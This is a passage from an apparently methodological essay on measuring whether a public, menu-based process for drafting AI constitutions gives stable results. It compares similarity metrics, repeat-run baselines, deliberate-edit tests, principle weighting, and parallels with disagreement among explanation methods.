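*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) reports this problem in law. Nine language models each turned ten EU legal provisions into trees of logical conditions. Another model matched the conditions across trees, and a solver listed the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts. Pairs of trees that shared most of their structure still gave different verdicts in many cases. Comparing structure alone would not have revealed that the models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans police use of AI that sorts people by race from biometric data.

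### "The score is low, so the outcome is unstable"

The opposite argument has two main premises:

1. The metric doesn't fall much for changes that make no difference.
2. The score is below the repeat-run baseline by more than chance would explain.
3. Therefore, the menu changed the outcome in a way that matters.

Paraphrasing every principle in set A is a counterexample to premise 1, because the exact Jaccard index between the original and the paraphrase is 0, the same as for two sets with nothing in common. Ding and colleagues found an equivalent fault in PWCCA, a measure of similarity between neural network representations. They compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, the networks' seventh layers were less similar to each other than a seventh layer was to any other layer in its own network. This would suggest that the seed matters more than the depth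 of the layer.

The tau of 0.6 between menus A and B is a counterexample to premise 2. Two runs of menu A would average a tau of about 0.67, so a value that looks like moderate disagreement between menus is close to what repeating the same menu would give.

Inviting the same people to vote on both menus would not remove this noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When one person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Agreeing or disagreeing with a short statement is easier, so votes on a menu may be steadier.

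The same work shows why repeat runs must use the same rules for excluding participants. Inconsistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Two runs with the same menu and public could therefore differ because one team screened participants more strictly.

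A repeat-run baseline can also understate instability. If a language model does the merging and rewording at fixed settings, rerunning it on the same votes may produce exactly the same text, and any difference between menus will then look meaningful. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) studied committees of five AI agents that discussed a question over several rounds. In one setup, exact reruns were identical, but nearly identical prompts often led to a different final decision.

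The solution is to add a run with a trivially different menu, such as one with the statements reordered or a few commas moved. If that changes the outcome as much as a new set of seed statements does, the process is unstable, but the content of the new seeds didn't cause the difference.

### Testing a metric with deliberate edits

We can check how a metric responds to change before anyone votes. Ding and colleagues say a good measure needs sensitivity, which means it responds to changes that matter, and specificity, which means it ignores changes that don't. Both terms come from statistical testing. We can test for both by making edits to a principle set that clearly do or don't matter, then using the metric to compare each edited version with the original.

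The table does this for set A. "Nearest neighbor" is the average cosine between each original principle and the closest one in the edited set. The table uses a cosine of 0.82 for a paraphrase or half of a split principle, 0.87 for a negation, and 0.30 for unrelated principles. The stance-blind matching accepts any pair with a cosine of at least 0.80.

| Edit to set A | Score should | Tau | Exact Jaccard | Nearest neighbor | Stance-blind matching | Correct matching |
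|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase all five | Stay high | Undefined | 0 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap T and H in the ranking | Stay high | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split V into two principles | Stay high | 1 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 or 0.83 |
| Replace R with N | Fall clearly | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Delete H | Fall clearly | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replace all five | Reach its minimum | Undefined | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

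Tau fails completely as a test of the principle sets. The only edit that lowers it is the harmless swap of T and H.

Comparing each of the three harmless edits with each of the three harmful ones makes the other columns easier to judge. A good metric would give the harmless edit the higher score in all nine comparisons. If a tie counts as half, the exact Jaccard index gets 4.5 out of nine, no better than chance, and the nearest-neighbor score gets six.

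The stance-blind matching and the correct matching restricted to equivalent principles both get seven, but they have different faults. The stance-blind matching gives a perfect score to a set with a reversed principle, and the restricted matching penalizes splitting the privacy principle more than deleting the one about self-harm.

Correct matching gets all nine if one half of a split principle counts as a match for the whole. But the split still scores only slightly higher (0.83) than the deletion (0.80), and in a list of 75 principles, splitting one and deleting one both give 0.987.

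The behavioral measure needs the same test. Agreement between models should stay at the repeat-run baseline after the paraphrase, the swap and the split, and should fall on prompts about drugs and self-harm after the negation and the deletion. Replacing all five principles shows the minimum agreement to expect, which may be high. If two models with unrelated principles still give the same decision on 90% of ordinary prompts, because most prompts have nothing to do with either set, then 95% agreement between A and B is only halfway between that minimum and full agreement.

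*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures that compare neural networks, combines the two approaches. In some tests, the similarity scores should follow differences in the networks' predictions. In others, the researchers know which networks should be similar because of how they trained them.

A test mostly measures wording if every paraphrase uses new words and every negation changes a single word. Frias found that, in such a test, the reversed instruction scored higher than the faithful one in every comparison for 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task. That pattern disappeared once paraphrases and reversals were equally close to the original wording. The test set should therefore include some paraphrases that keep most of the words and some reversals that change most of them.

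One person should write the edits used to tune the metric, and another should write the ones used to test it. Frias tried to repair a similarity check by making it account for word overlap. The revised check scored 0.75 on the first set of texts and 0.53 on a separately written set (chance is 0.5). Frias had predicted a score of at least 0.70 on the second set.

Someone also has to check that each edit does what it is supposed to do. *perturber* (2026) describes software that automatically rewords text in ways meant to preserve its meaning. A language model rated how well the edits did this. Formatting changes scored a perfect 1.00, but changes to individual words scored 0.74. Edits that deliberately changed the content scored 0.15, which suggests that the model could distinguish them from edits meant to preserve meaning. The check also uncovered two bugs in the software. For a constitution,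 a person can do this check by reading all the paraphrases.

### More than two menus

Two menus can show that the choice of menu sometimes matters, but not how often. With ten menus there are 45 pairs of outcomes, and the usual summary, as Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell describe it for feature selection, is the average over all pairs. For $K$ outcomes $P_1, \dots, P_K$ and a similarity $s$,

$$\bar s = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(P_i,P_j)$$

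Suppose nine of the menus lead to the same principle set and the tenth leads to a set with nothing in common with it. The nine identical sets form 36 pairs with a similarity of 1, and the tenth set forms nine pairs with a similarity of 0, so the average is 36/45 = 0.8 and the minimum is 0.

Suppose instead that the public chooses nine principles from every menu, eight of which are always the same, while the ninth is different each time. Any two sets share eight of ten distinct principles, so every pair has a Jaccard index of 0.8. The average is again 0.8, but now the minimum is too. Here the public can rely on eight principles whatever the menu, whereas in the other case it can't rely on any.

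The minimum distinguishes the two cases, but it falls as the number of menus grows, just as the best of many comparisons rises, so it needs a baseline with the same number of runs. In the small example, R keeps fifth place in about 77% of runs of menu A. Over ten runs, there is a 93% chance that something else is selected at least once, which lowers the minimum to 0.67 or less even though the menu stays the same.

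It also helps to report how often each principle is selected, counting only menus that offered it or an equivalent. A plot can reveal an odd menu too. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell describe using multidimensional scaling, which maps outcomes so that similar ones are close together. Nine identical outcomes would appear as a single point, with a very different tenth far away.

Ten menus are still few. If one of the ten gives a different result, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such menus runs from 0.3% to 45%. Even that interval assumes the ten are a random sample of all reasonable menus, but menus written by the same team could share blind spots.

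The average similarity describes what to expect from a typical menu better than the minimum does. The minimum matters more if the concern is that someone could write a menu to get a particular constitution. In that case, deliberately trying to write such a menu would be more informative than sampling menus at random.

### Giving some principles more weight

The score for the correct matching falls by the same amount whether the deleted principle is about self-harm or politeness. That would satisfy the standard in *SAGE* (2025), a text similarity benchmark under which scores should fall in proportion to the amount of content removed. But in a constitution, the amount of text removed is a poor measure of how important it was.

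One fix is to give each principle a weight $w$ and divide the weight of the matched principles by the total weight, counting each matched pair once:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched}}w}{\sum_{\text{all}}w}$$

If H has a weight of 10 and every other principle a weight of 1, deleting H from set A lowers the score to 4/14 = 0.29 instead of 0.80. But weights also give whoever sets them a great deal of control over the result. For A against B:

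| Weights | Matched score |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0.67 |
| Share of voters in support | 0.76 |
| H counts ten times as much | 0.87 |
| R and N count ten times as much | 0.17 |

Weighting principles by support, which seems democratic, gives the least weight to R and N, the principles people disagree about most. R and N are also closest to the cutoff, so they are the most likely to enter or leave the chosen set when the menu changes. Weighting by support therefore tends to make a process look more stable.

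Weighting principles by how often they apply can hide the loss of one that rarely applies but matters when it does. If principle H applies to one conversation in 200 and each of the other four applies to one in ten, the similarity score would still be 0.99 after deleting H. Weighting by frequency multiplied by the harm from a failure would be better, but someone would have to estimate that harm.

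The constitution usually doesn't specify how much weight each principle gets, because a flat list leaves priorities to the model that applies it. One could try to estimate that model's weights by removing each principle in turn and measuring how much the answers change, but the estimates would apply only to that model and those prompts. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* found that the properties of single principles poorly predicted how well the whole list performed. Refining the principles so that they applied more often and predicted people's choices more accurately improved the whole constitution's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

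The developer has a conflict of interest, since it may want to show that its process is stable. A fairer option is to ask a separate sample of the public how serious it would be if each principle were missing. Their ratings will be noisy, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a range of plausible weights and report how much the score changes.

Weighting may be unsuitable for a few principles. Even if H had a weight of 10, losing it from a list of 75 would leave a score of 74/84 = 0.88. An alternative is to keep a short list of principles whose loss or reversal counts as a failure, whatever the overall score.

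### A similar dispute about explaining predictions

Researchers who try to explain AI models' predictions have argued over disagreements of this kind for years. An explanation method gives each feature of the input, such as a person's age or a word in a sentence, a number showing how much it contributed to the prediction and in which direction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 counted different top features, 19 counted opposite directions and 18 counted a different order of features. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, because different methods use different scales.

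The team turned these answers into six measures. Two compare the order of a chosen set of features. The other four give the share of the top $k$ features that match, under increasingly strict conditions for a match. We can apply those four to menus A and B by treating each principle's topic as a feature and its stance as the feature's direction. The five topics are truth, self-harm, mistakes, privacy and drugs.

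| Measure | What has to match | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Topic | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Topic and stance | 0.8 |
| Rank agreement | Topic and position | 0.2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Topic, stance and position | 0 |

Drugs is the only topic in the same position on both lists, in fifth place, but the stances on it are opposite. Feature agreement wrongly counts this as a match, as careless embedding matching does. Sign agreement corrects the error and would be a useful addition to any comparison of constitutions.

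Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, while feature agreement reached 0.61 for one pair. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both divide an image into regions, agreed well on all six measures, with scores from 0.82 to 0.95. Among methods that score every pixel, the rank correlation for one pair was only 0.001. The choice of unit may matter as much as the choice of measure, as it does when editors split or merge principles.

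Chance explains some of the differences between Krishna and colleagues' measures. One of their datasets, about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, had only seven features, and they compared the top five. Any two top fives must then share at least three features, and random ones would average 0.71 on feature agreement. Random orders would also average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. The team reported that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures, as they would be by chance alone.

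*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts' exact scores for business ideas often agreed no better than chance, while the Jaccard index for the ideas each expert rated above the median was higher. The measure of exact agreement corrects for chance, but the Jaccard index doesn't, and two random halves of a list have an index of about 0.33. The higher Jaccard index is therefore only partial evidence that experts agree on which ideas are good.

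When explanation methods disagreed, most of the people using them had no good way to choose between them. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they ran into such disagreements at work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favorite method, and five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

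*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that different explanation methods would agree on them. This makes the explanations more consistent, but high agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right. The organizers of a public process could make the same mistake by adjusting the menu until the stability score looked good.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that many of the disagreements arise because the methods calculate different quantities. For example, some measure a feature's contribution relative to a blank input, and others relative to an average one. Usually, no one can say which method is correct without first specifying the quantity they want. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. Similarly, for A and B, the correlation of 0.999 and the Jaccard index of 0.43 are both correct, but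 the correlation compares support for five shared statements, while the Jaccard index compares the exact wording of the winners.

### Choosing a metric before seeing the results

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, groups its metrics by what they measure. One metric tests whether a model can find the items that divide people, and another tests how far its predictions are from the actual split. A model that predicts 50% for every item does well on the second test for divisive items but fails the first, so reporting both metrics reveals the failure.

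For menus, the main questions and metrics are:

| Question | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Did people judge the shared statements alike? | Change in support for each statement | Sampling error |
| Did the same shared statements win? | Overlap among shared statements | Chance and repeat runs |
| Do the two sets require the same things? | Correct matching, plus the number of opposed pairs | Chance and repeat runs, matched in the same way |
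| Did anything serious disappear or reverse? | A list of unmatched and opposed principles | None; people read the list |
| Would users notice? | Agreement on ordinary prompts and on contested topics | Repeat runs of one set |
| Could some menu give a very different result? | Minimum similarity over many menus | Minimum over as many repeat runs |

For behavior, the baseline can be well below 100%, as the 80.5% self-agreement in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* showed.

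Organizers should choose the metric, the threshold and the baselines before they see the results, because each choice can change the conclusion. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) used several metrics to rank models that predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. On the 50 most affected genes, two of the metrics ranked the models in nearly the same order (tau = 0.83), but on 4,000 genes their rankings were almost unrelated (tau = 0.03). A team that chose the cutoff after seeing these results could have reported either that the two metrics largely agreed or that they barely agreed at all.

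This can happen in good faith. Frias twice held a false result as a headline claim because of a confusion between wording and meaning, which was the subject of the work. A review with scoring rules fixed in advance caught both errors. The risk also grows with the number of metrics to choose from. If ten independent metrics each had a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a process is stable, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower by an unknown amount.

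In a plan for menus A and B, the organizers could have two coders label every pair of principles as equivalent, broader, narrower, opposed or unrelated, without knowing which menu each principle came from. They would conclude that the menu changed the outcome if the matched Jaccard index was lower than 95% of the scores from repeat runs, or if any opposed pair appeared that didn't also appear in those runs. They can test this rule before the vote with deliberate edits, which need no voters. They can still report other metrics afterwards, as long as they say which ones they chose after seeing the data.
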